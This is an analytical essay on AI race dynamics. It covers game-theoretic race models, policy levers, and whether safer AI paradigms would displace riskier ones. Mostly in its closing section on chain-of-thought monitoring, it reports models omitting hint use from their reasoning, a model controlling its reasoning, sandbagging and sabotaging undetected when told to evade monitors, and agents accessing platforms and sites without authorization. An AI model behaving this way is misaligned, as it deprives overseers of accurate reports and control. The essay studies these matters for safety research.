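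A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider first the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, since all the teams are equally safe in equilibrium. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε of risk for nothing. Setting the gain, ε × s × e/µ, equal to the cost, ε/n, gives

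s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with more teams and more enmity. It falls as µ rises, because a high µ means skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it gives up as much safety as it must to stop the second team from competing. Its safety is then its lead divided by e. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

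| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages are high partly because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The directions of the effects are more useful, though two of them can reverse. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the lower rows, but it is more dangerous with µ = 2 and two fully hostile teams (42% against 33%). When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

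In the model, a lower alignment tax would also reduce the chance of disaster. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, and a new approach that halved this loss would have the same effect as doubling µ. With two fully hostile teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero, but with five such teams it would fall only from 80% to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the best intervention may be to direct research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team little, which is a reason to look for a safer paradigm with a low tax.

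A newer model supports the point about crowding. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

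### When waiting offers no protection

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out this logic for two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The AI is worth V if it is aligned, which has probability π. If it is misaligned, both players lose D, whoever deployed it. Deployment costs I, and the player that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

- for the leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
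- for the follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys first when the leader's payoff is larger. The term (1 − π)D is in both payoffs and cancels, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. The players race once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). But leading is worth more than zero only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where both players race to deploy something they expect to leave them worse off.

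Suppose π is 90%, D is 1,000, I is 10 and S is zero. The players race once V passes about 11, although leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 122. If V is 60, the leader expects to lose 56 and the follower expects to lose 100, so leading is better by 44. Doubling D makes both outcomes worse by 100, so the difference stays at 44.

The cancellation requires the risk of ruin to be the same whether a player deploys or waits, which is a strong condition. It holds if the rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead that if our player waits, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys. Waiting then brings an average loss of 100q, and deploying first is better only if q is above 56%. If D doubles, q has to be above 78%, so a larger catastrophe does deter. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon,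 in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, since their players choose before the race begins and his choose when it is under way. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a rival's deployment can still be avoided.

Shared ruin cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, but it still affects the decision about what to deploy. Suppose our leader could use a safer approach that raised π from 90% to 95%. Its expected loss would fall from 56 to 3, so it would give up as much as 53 for the improvement if it could still deploy first. If the extra work might let the rival overtake it with the old approach, it would accept up to about a 55% chance of that. On these numbers, even a developer in a suicide race has a strong reason to adopt a safer approach, provided that the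 extra work doesn't use up its lead.

However, a developer that believes its own approach is safer has another reason to race. If the rival's chance of alignment is 80% and the developer's is 90%, the advantage of going first rises from 44 to 144. Tan calls the extra 100 the saviour premium and notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their participation in roughly this way. Unlike ordinary shared ruin, the premium grows with D, so the people most worried about catastrophe may be the most eager to go first.

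### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a simple race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But winners and tied players could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

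In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe for nine rounds, the average length, would tie and expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. Participants in this group still chose Unsafe often. The researchers had predicted that a maximum risk of 90% would produce more caution than one of 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

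The 338 participants in the analysis were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest analyses, the odds rose by 80% to 90% for a participant who had just played Safe and was level with the opponent. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this result was less robust and lost statistical significance when the analysis left out each player's first choice.

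If this carries over to companies, increasing a company's own loss from an accident may influence its choices less than the payoff table implies, and rivals' visible actions may matter more. But the experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion. The researchers found the patterns only after their planned tests had failed. Every group faced the same competition, so the results can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment doesn't test Tan's claim about ruin that everyone shares.

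### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its policy setting safety conditions on its own development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. This closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' case of full information, in which the leader can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead.

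OpenAI's conduct in the autumn fits the race models less well. In July, many AI agents accessed the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorization. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects this incident with growing pressure from federal agencies. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved a model planned for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

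Under the original payoff table, a developer would not have stopped while its rivals continued. The most likely explanation seems to be that the private cost had risen, since break-ins by a company's own agents bring investigations and frighten customers, which a general contribution to global risk does not do. The pauses also count somewhat against Tan's prediction that "warning shots" (limited disasters) will not decisively change a race. But he makes an exception for events that lead to new liability, and his model concerns the final decision to deploy AGI, which nobody faced in September.

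The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). We would expect this division from the payoff table. A company can take a measure alone if it loses little by doing so, but a measure that sets it back more, such as slowing down, is worth taking only if rivals do the same. Altman's reply suggests that companies may copy caution as well as recklessness. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise find that a firm's credible commitment to move more slowly should lead its competitors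 to slow down.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts, they agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, to have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and to have independent board committees review the audits and enforce any repairs. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and aimed to hold the first board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

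An accord like this is consistent with both the optimistic and the pessimistic models. Auditors cost little compared with a frontier training run, and the signatories compete mainly with one another, so each loses little by joining. UChicago News quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support common rules out of self-interest, because the rules relieve the pressure to keep pace. The accord will face a harder test when an auditor finds a problem that would delay one firm's release while its competitors go ahead.

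Even a strict accord would be only indirect evidence about whether developers would switch to a safer paradigm. The pauses, evaluators and audits all concern how carefully companies build the kind of system they already build. A company willing to pause may not be willing to switch, because it can end a pause within weeks, while switching could mean discarding years of work.

### Levers that change the forecast

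A legal mandate changes the payoff table most directly. If A gains 5 by holding out, a fine of more than 5 removes that gain, provided violators are always caught. If regulators catch only a quarter of them, the fine must exceed 20. But a mandate can shift business to developers it doesn't cover. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that countries may regulate too little for this reason. According to Baker Botts, the US administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

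Liability makes a developer pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. Tan calculates that a leader would wait for the socially best moment if it owed 2D for a misaligned deployment, because each of the two players loses D. He concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, and no court could collect afterwards. He therefore suggests making developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. In the example where going first was worth 44 and the AI had a 10% chance of failing, a penalty applied only after failure would have to exceed 440 to make the developer wait, while a certain forfeit for deploying without a certificate would only have to exceed 44.

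American policy on liability may soon be clearer. The new federal Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the group's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027.

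Raising the price of compute looks like an easy way to slow a race, but it can make the race more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while safety raises the odds that it avoids a disaster. Their condition depends on three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

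- α is the rise in the odds of avoiding disaster from 1% more safety compute.
- β is the rise in performance from 1% more performance compute.
- θ is the fall in the odds of avoiding disaster from 1% more performance.

Spending 1% more on both therefore changes the odds of avoiding disaster by about α − θβ percent. If this is negative, bigger systems are more dangerous even when safety spending keeps pace. Dearer compute makes developers buy less of both, so among identical developers it raises safety if and only if

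θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1, and a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If it halves both kinds of spending, that chance rises to about 91.5% when θ is 1.5 but falls to about 88.3% when θ is 0.5. Both results are for a fixed division of spending. Jensen and colleagues let developers change the division, and the condition held at all the values they tested by computer, though they did not prove it mathematically.

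The condition implies that the right compute policy could depend on the paradigm. If a paradigm's systems stay easy to make safe as they become more capable, its θ is low and expensive compute would do harm. The number of competitors may also matter. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer in a small market and more dangerous in a crowded one.

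Subsidies can also lower or raise the risk, depending on their size and who receives them. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough compute subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can afford to spend on safety. This result assumes that the developer only wants to win, and it is weaker if the developer also values having more powerful AI sooner. A smaller subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful can backfire by pushing its rival to cut corners. It can be better to subsidise the less careful developer, which responds to the reduced pressure by spending more on safety. A funder who wants to support the most responsible laboratory should therefore ask whether the money would end the competition or only intensify it. Governments could instead run their own project that puts safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and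 his co-authors think this might also encourage private firms to be more cautious.

Agreements work best in the version of the payoff table with two stable outcomes, where each developer would adopt if it were confident that the other would. That confidence requires some way to check, and models conflict on whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, although they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Jensen and colleagues cite later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race early on, when it shows that rivals are far from finishing, and to cause a sprint near the end, when it shows that one is close.

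One way to reconcile these results is to monitor developers' precautions more closely than their progress. Tan's own remedy is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that gives the second player part of the winner's profits. In the earlier example, the players would not wait as long as they should unless the follower received about 48% of the prize, nearly an equal split. A smaller share would help but would leave part of the suicide region in place.

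## Comparing the forecast with past substitutions

Race models predict adoption from assumed payoffs. We can also forecast it from history, by checking how much use of harmful technologies fell when people promoted safer ones. AI safety researchers disagree about what that history shows.

### Can anyone steer a technology?

In an online discussion in 2025, one researcher proposed developing safer AI so that the leading companies would have something to switch to and would find it easier to take warning signs in their existing systems seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought it would be very hard to make a quite different and safer paradigm competitive enough, and his other hopes seemed more achievable to him.

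Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another AI safety researcher, agreed and described a general pattern. A technology harms the public but survives because each user benefits from it. Reformers then develop a substitute that works on different principles and does the same job without the harm, but is slightly less competitive. He thought these reformers overestimate their influence over what gets built, and that they like the plan partly because it is pleasant to believe in. He would rather reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, or ban or regulate the technology.

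His example of a successful substitute was the plastic billiard ball. As he recalled, people developed it partly to save elephants, but it replaced ivory because it was far cheaper. If that is typical, a safer substitute will need little help to replace the original if it is also cheaper, but help won't be enough if it is slightly worse.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that solar and wind already supplied a very large share of energy, and that renewables had reached about 40% of the total in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel objected that this figure was for European electricity. He had meant all energy use worldwide, and he put solar's share of that at about 2%. He also doubted that subsidies had done much to make solar competitive.

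He was right to separate electricity from energy, but neither percentage measures displacement. If a country generates 100 units of electricity from fossil fuels and adds 67 units from renewables, the renewable share reaches 40% even though fossil generation hasn't fallen. A 2% share is possible even if every unit of solar power displaced a full unit of coal.

Other participants pointed out that governments often make products less competitive for the sake of safety, and one listed leaded petrol, asbestos and CFC refrigerants among the technologies that societies had turned against. These cases are weaker objections than they look, because bans were among the strategies Gietelink Oldenziel preferred. But they suggest he was wrong to treat bans and substitutes as competing strategies. Another participant noted that a government's willingness to accept a less competitive technology depends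 partly on whether a viable substitute is available in time.

### Limiting the paradigm first

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI, proposes using a limit and a substitute together. His comment is part of his full response in Cotra's 2023 *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, and readers of the survey singled it out for discussion. Cotra asked 47 experienced people in the field whether funding research on what language models can do in practice would do more harm than good, before inviting that research in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive about funding it or leaned that way, while Soares answered "No idea".

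Soares thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared. He expected developers either to continue into disaster or to realise they were in deep trouble, slow down greatly and take another route, perhaps even whole brain emulation. He therefore wanted people to start putting hard limits on capabilities in the present paradigm and working on alternatives. He hoped these alternatives could compete with what individuals can do on home computers, though they would not have to compete with ever larger models.

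Under an effective limit, the substitute competes mainly with whatever people can still build despite the limit, which is presumably why Soares mentioned home computers. A paradigm several years behind the leading companies might therefore be good enough.

The substitute should get credit only for the difference it makes to the limit. Suppose a limit would stop 50 units of riskier activity if no substitute existed, but 60 if one did, because governments would grant fewer exemptions. If people take up 40 units of the substitute, its displacement ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, because it accounts for only 10 of the 60 units stopped. If no government would impose the limit without a substitute, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. The whole plan depends on governments imposing such a limit, and Soares's response did not explain how to get them to do so.

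### Fifty years of energy data

Researchers have estimated displacement ratios for energy. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, used World Bank data for 1960–2009 to test the common assumption that each unit of non-fossil energy replaces a unit of fossil energy. York, a sociologist, estimated a relationship of roughly this form:

F = δ × N + effect of income + country effect + year effect + error

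F is a country's fossil energy use per person in a given year, and N is its non-fossil energy use per person. The country effect removes lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect removes worldwide changes such as international energy prices. The regression then compares changes within countries. It tests whether a country's fossil use grew less when its non-fossil energy use grew more than expected from its income and the general trend.

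A δ of −1 means full displacement, and a δ of zero means the new energy added to the old without displacing any. The displacement ratio is therefore −δ. York ran each model twice, once controlling only for income and once also controlling for urbanisation, manufacturing and the proportion of children and old people in the population.

| Non-fossil source | Fossil energy displaced per unit, controlling for income | With the added controls |
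|---|---|---|
| All sources, total energy | 0.128 | 0.219 |
| All sources, electricity only | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Nuclear electricity | 0.221 | 0.163 |
| Hydroelectricity | 0.099 | 0.086 |
| Other renewable electricity | −0.048 | −0.018 |

On the lowest estimate for all sources, a country needed almost 13 units of non-fossil electricity to displace one unit of fossil electricity. The estimated displacement from other renewables is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nuclear fission, which Gietelink Oldenziel had named as a better answer to climate change than steering towards new technologies, displaced the most, but each unit of nuclear electricity displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil electricity.

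By the break-even rule, a safer kind of AI with a ratio of 0.219 would lower total risk only if it were more than 4.6 times safer than the system it displaces. With a ratio of 0.079, it would have to be nearly 13 times safer. Energy sources such as wind can meet this requirement because they emit so little carbon compared with coal, but a safer AI paradigm might not have such a large advantage.

York's estimates of displacement could be too low, however. A country whose demand for electricity is growing unusually fast may build dams and coal plants at the same time. Income and the other controls capture only part of that demand, so the dams would seem to displace less coal than they did. Exports cause a similar error in the electricity models. These count power where it is generated, so they leave out any coal plant that a dam replaces across the border. Controlling for income could also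 make the estimates too high, because it hides any extra fuel people burn when abundant energy makes their country richer.

The result for other renewables is the least informative about the present. They supplied less than 4% of the world total, and York warned that their potential was hard to judge at such a small scale. Solar and wind have since grown a great deal, but *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?* (Sikirica, 2024), a study of 146 countries through 2021, still found only partial displacement globally.

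The ratio may also depend on the country. York found no significant difference between richer and poorer countries, or between decades, although the BBC's *Fossil fuels*, an article about the study, plausibly suggested that renewables in developing countries may replace nothing because they often supply places that had no grid connection. Sikirica found that countries in the "semiperiphery", an intermediate position in the world economy, displaced fossil fuels at a higher rate on average than the dominant "core" countries. She takes this as further evidence that existing fossil fuel infrastructure matters, which fits York's suggestion that such infrastructure, along with the industry's political power, keeps countries dependent on fossil fuels.

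York still saw a use for alternative energy, since a society that gives up fossil fuels has to get its energy from somewhere. He thought suppressing fossil fuels directly, for example with a carbon tax, would probably work much better than only expanding alternatives, and that alternatives might displace more fossil fuel under such a policy. His view is close to Soares's plan for AI, and it supports Gietelink Oldenziel's doubts about relying on a substitute alone.

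### Why AI could be different

Nobody could yet repeat York's calculation for AI. It requires many separate markets, decades of data and a common unit, but the leading AI companies sell to much the same world market. An analyst might compare industries or companies that gained access to a safer system at different times, but they would still have to separate the effect of the system from the growth in demand that led people to buy it.

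Displacement could be higher in AI than in energy. A power station runs for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models within a year or so, which gives them frequent chances to switch to a safer system. Chips also limit how much AI anyone can run. While their supply is fixed, computing power used for a safer system is not available for a riskier one, so the ratio measured in computing power could be close to 1. It would fall as chipmakers expanded production to meet the extra demand.

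Other differences suggest less displacement. A kilowatt-hour from a wind farm does the same work as one from a coal plant, but a system that only answers questions can't replace an agent that operates a computer. Demand for AI may also be able to grow more than demand for electricity, so people could use a new system for many new tasks while still using older systems for all their existing ones.

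The displacement ratio may also be less informative for AI. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage, so displacing half of the emissions avoids about half of the harm. With AI, a few of the most capable systems might pose most of the risk. A safer paradigm could replace 90% of ordinary uses, and so have a high displacement ratio, without affecting those systems.

### Two safety methods that AI companies could adopt

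The closest precedents come from AI itself, where companies have had to decide whether to adopt methods that researchers recommended partly for safety. One such method is process supervision, in which the developer rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer (outcome supervision).

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) argued that process supervision is inherently safer than outcome supervision, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour, which a model may learn to exploit. The researchers compared the two by training separate models to grade solutions to mathematics problems. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each grader chose the one it rated highest. The grader trained on individual steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, against 72%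 for the grader trained on final answers.

The method seemed to offer companies both safety and better performance, which was about as good a start as a safety method could have. The researchers called this combination a negative alignment tax and hoped it would encourage adoption, though they did not know whether it would hold outside mathematics.

Yet when reasoning models became popular, much of the published work used outcome rewards. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek gave several reasons for not using process rewards. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labels are too slow and expensive to produce at scale. The model being trained can also exploit flaws in the model that grades its steps, and retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates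 the process. By contrast, a simple program can check the answer to many mathematics problems or run a piece of code. The Chinese company Moonshot AI likewise reported strong results for its Kimi k1.5 model without process rewards.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI used the graders to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote them. DeepSeek agreed that process rewards were good for choosing among answers, but found that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantage was too small to justify the extra computing power. The negative tax was real, but OpenAI measured it in a different use from the one that became commercially important. Both companies also worried that a model would exploit its reward, though OpenAI saw this as a danger of judging only outcomes and DeepSeek saw it as a danger of using another model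 to judge the steps.

Process supervision has since partly returned. In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, trained with a grader that checks whether a whole mathematical proof is rigorous. Outcome rewards were not enough because a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. Developers also use language models to grade work against written criteria when no program can check it. The largest companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much they now use each method. But DeepSeek's stated reasons for avoiding process rewards, and later for returning to something like them, were mainly about performance.

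Human-feedback training spread much faster. Safety researchers helped develop it to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, but it also made language models such as InstructGPT much easier to use. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, and its main competitors adopted versions of the method. It appealed even to companies that weren't worried about catastrophe, and they could add it to language models they had already trained.

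However, wide adoption does not imply a high displacement ratio. Most chatbot users had never used a raw language model, so most of this activity was new. Suppose a riskier product would have had 100 users, and a safer and better product attracts all of them plus 300 people who would otherwise have used nothing. The safer product has the entire market, but only 100 of its 400 users would otherwise have used the riskier one, so its displacement ratio is 0.25. The same could happen with any safety method that succeeds by making AI more useful.

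### Choosing a range

The substitutes that spread without legal pressure all gave their buyers something besides safety. Plastic billiard balls cost less, and training with human feedback produced a better assistant. Each also did the job its users already wanted done. Process supervision seemed to have the same advantages until developers needed a reward that took little computation in very large training runs. Where a substitute was worse for its users, as many replacements for banned products were, governments had to ban the original.

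This suggests a rough rule for choosing a range of displacement ratios when no law restricts the riskier approach. The ranges below are illustrative judgements, not published estimates.

| The safer approach, compared with the riskier one | Range of displacement ratios (illustrative) | Effect on total risk if it is five times safer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same job at least as well for the same cost or less | 0.25 to 1 | Falls |
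| Does the same job but costs more or performs worse | 0 to 0.25 | Could rise or fall |
| Does a different job | −0.1 to 0.1 | Rises |

The bottom of the first range comes from the example of a product that takes over its market and makes it four times larger. If the market grew more than that, the figure would have to be lower. The top of the second range is slightly above York's highest estimate. The third range goes below zero because people may, for instance, want an agent to carry out plans that the new kind of AI has given them. Where a law does restrict the riskier approach, the analyst should estimate how much activity the law stops with and without the substitute, as in the example based on Soares's plan.

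An approach should go in the first row only if someone other than its inventors has tested it at the scale and in the kind of training that competitors use. Process supervision would not have met this standard in 2023, although the published result seemed to put it in that row.

The rule's numbers rest on only one well-studied industry and a few examples from AI, and people remember conspicuous successes and failures better than substitutes that took a modest share. The rule also treats an approach's position as fixed, although costs can change greatly. If early support makes an approach cheap enough to move from the second row to the first, that support has done more good than the approach's present position suggests. Neither Habryka nor Gietelink Oldenziel settled this point in the argument about solar power, because it depends on how much of the fall in price was caused by subsidies.

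If an analyst is unsure which row applies, averaging the ratios can mislead, because a successful approach will also be used more. Suppose that an approach carries a 1% risk per unit and its rival 5%. The approach has a 20% chance of succeeding, with 5 units of use and a ratio of 0.6, and an 80% chance of remaining marginal, with 1 unit of use and a ratio of 0.1. Success would lower total risk by 10 percentage points and failure would raise it by 0.5, so on average total risk falls by 1.6 points. The average ratio, however, is 0.2, the break-even point, which wrongly suggests that backing the approach would make no difference. Backing such a substitute could therefore be worthwhile even if Gietelink Oldenziel is right that they rarely win, provided that the failures stay small.

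## Checking whether the safety survives competitive use

The break-even rule depends on both the displacement ratio and the safer system's risk. The estimate of that risk must reflect how people actually run the system, because competition can lead them to remove whatever made the original design safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that an approach carries a 1% risk as designed. If 80% of users use it unmodified and 20% turn it into an agent with a 6% risk, the average risk is 2%. The displacement ratio the approach needs against a rival with a 5% risk then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

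### Why people turn tools into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. It would calculate the best course of action and display it, and a person would decide whether to follow it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the best-known objection to this "tool AI" in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will earn more and learn more than tools.

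Agents earn more because a person who approves each step slows the work down. Suppose a job takes ten hours of machine work and one hour of human checking. Removing the checker saves only 9% of the time, which hardly seems worth the danger. But if the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the whole job takes 1.1 hours, and removing the checker saves 91%. The checker may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. According to Gwern, by around 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

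Agents learn more because they can choose what to learn from. For example, the right answer to a question might change from "no" to "yes" at some point on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that receives random examples needs roughly a thousand to locate that point to within 0.001. A system that picks its own examples needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining range each time. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and then self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength.

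Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it leaves out the cost of training the agent. Gwern accepts that agents can be harder to build and need more computing power, and that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption.

Eric Drexler replied in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Another researcher saw specialisation rather than the competition Gwern described, with most of the computation going into prediction on a fixed body of data and only a little into turning the predictor into a useful product. He put the first part at 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5. That may have been about right at the time, but a small addition can still decide whether a system acts on its own.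 Others pointed out that spreadsheets and word processors have stayed passive for decades without losing their market, and that language models had become very capable while showing little tendency to act on their own. The reply to the point about language models was that somebody had connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line in June 2020, within weeks of its release.

Gwern's commercial argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument, noting that companies make their systems more agentic because users want them to. But the spreadsheet example shows that this pressure varies by job, and is stronger when people mainly want something done than when they want to understand something before they decide.

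### What Christiano and Habryka predicted

Even if AI agents will be built anyway, some kinds may be safer than others. The 2023 debate about publishing evaluations of language-model agents began with a defence by Paul Christiano, who thought these agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He gave three reasons, in addition to an argument about timing.

One was that such an agent pursues a goal through individual steps that a person would rate highly. The model guesses at every step what people would approve of, so it should avoid sub-plans they would find unacceptable. Developers also don't have to give it a measurable target, which removes the usual cause of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend). He thought agents might become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

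He also expected good agent design to get more out of weaker models. He thought the danger that a model only pretends to share its developer's aims grows with the complexity of the model that training optimises as a whole. Splitting a task into parts that people understand also makes it easier to see what a system is doing and to intervene. He concluded only that, at a fixed level of capability, relying more on agents of this kind and less on larger models would be safer.

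Oliver Habryka objected that this described a narrow kind of agent that didn't work very well and that developers were unlikely to keep building. He thought AutoGPT, a popular program that had a language model set itself sub-tasks, did no better than a good prompt on almost every task. He expected the fastest route to capable agents to be end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, where training rewards only the final result. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop if we want to align it. He also thought models' reasoning would become hidden, because developers already rewarded short answers, which encourages a model to plan internally.

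Christiano replied that models did much better when they wrote out their thoughts, and that this ability came almost entirely from copying human reasoning. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. But he clarified that he was defending better ways of combining readable steps, not training the whole agent on outcomes. So the two men disagreed more about which design would be competitive than about which was safe.

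Another participant offered Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent, as a counterexample to Habryka's doubts about elaborate designs. Voyager had several components built around a language model, and its makers had removed them one at a time to show that they mattered. Habryka agreed it was a good example but still suspected that a company like OpenAI would rely mainly on reinforcement learning.

### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

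Christiano's case depends on an overseer being able to learn something true from the chain of thought. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. However, the models could often have answered such questions without much written reasoning, so they may leave out less on harder tasks.

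A model might also learn to write whatever an overseer wants to see. OpenAI published a test of this in March 2026. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. The models mostly failed to comply. This is reassuring because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning presumably can't disguise a plan there either.

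The reassurance lasted about six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast puts the rate of successful control at 60.9%, up from 16.1%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's documentation as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

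These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. The company found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

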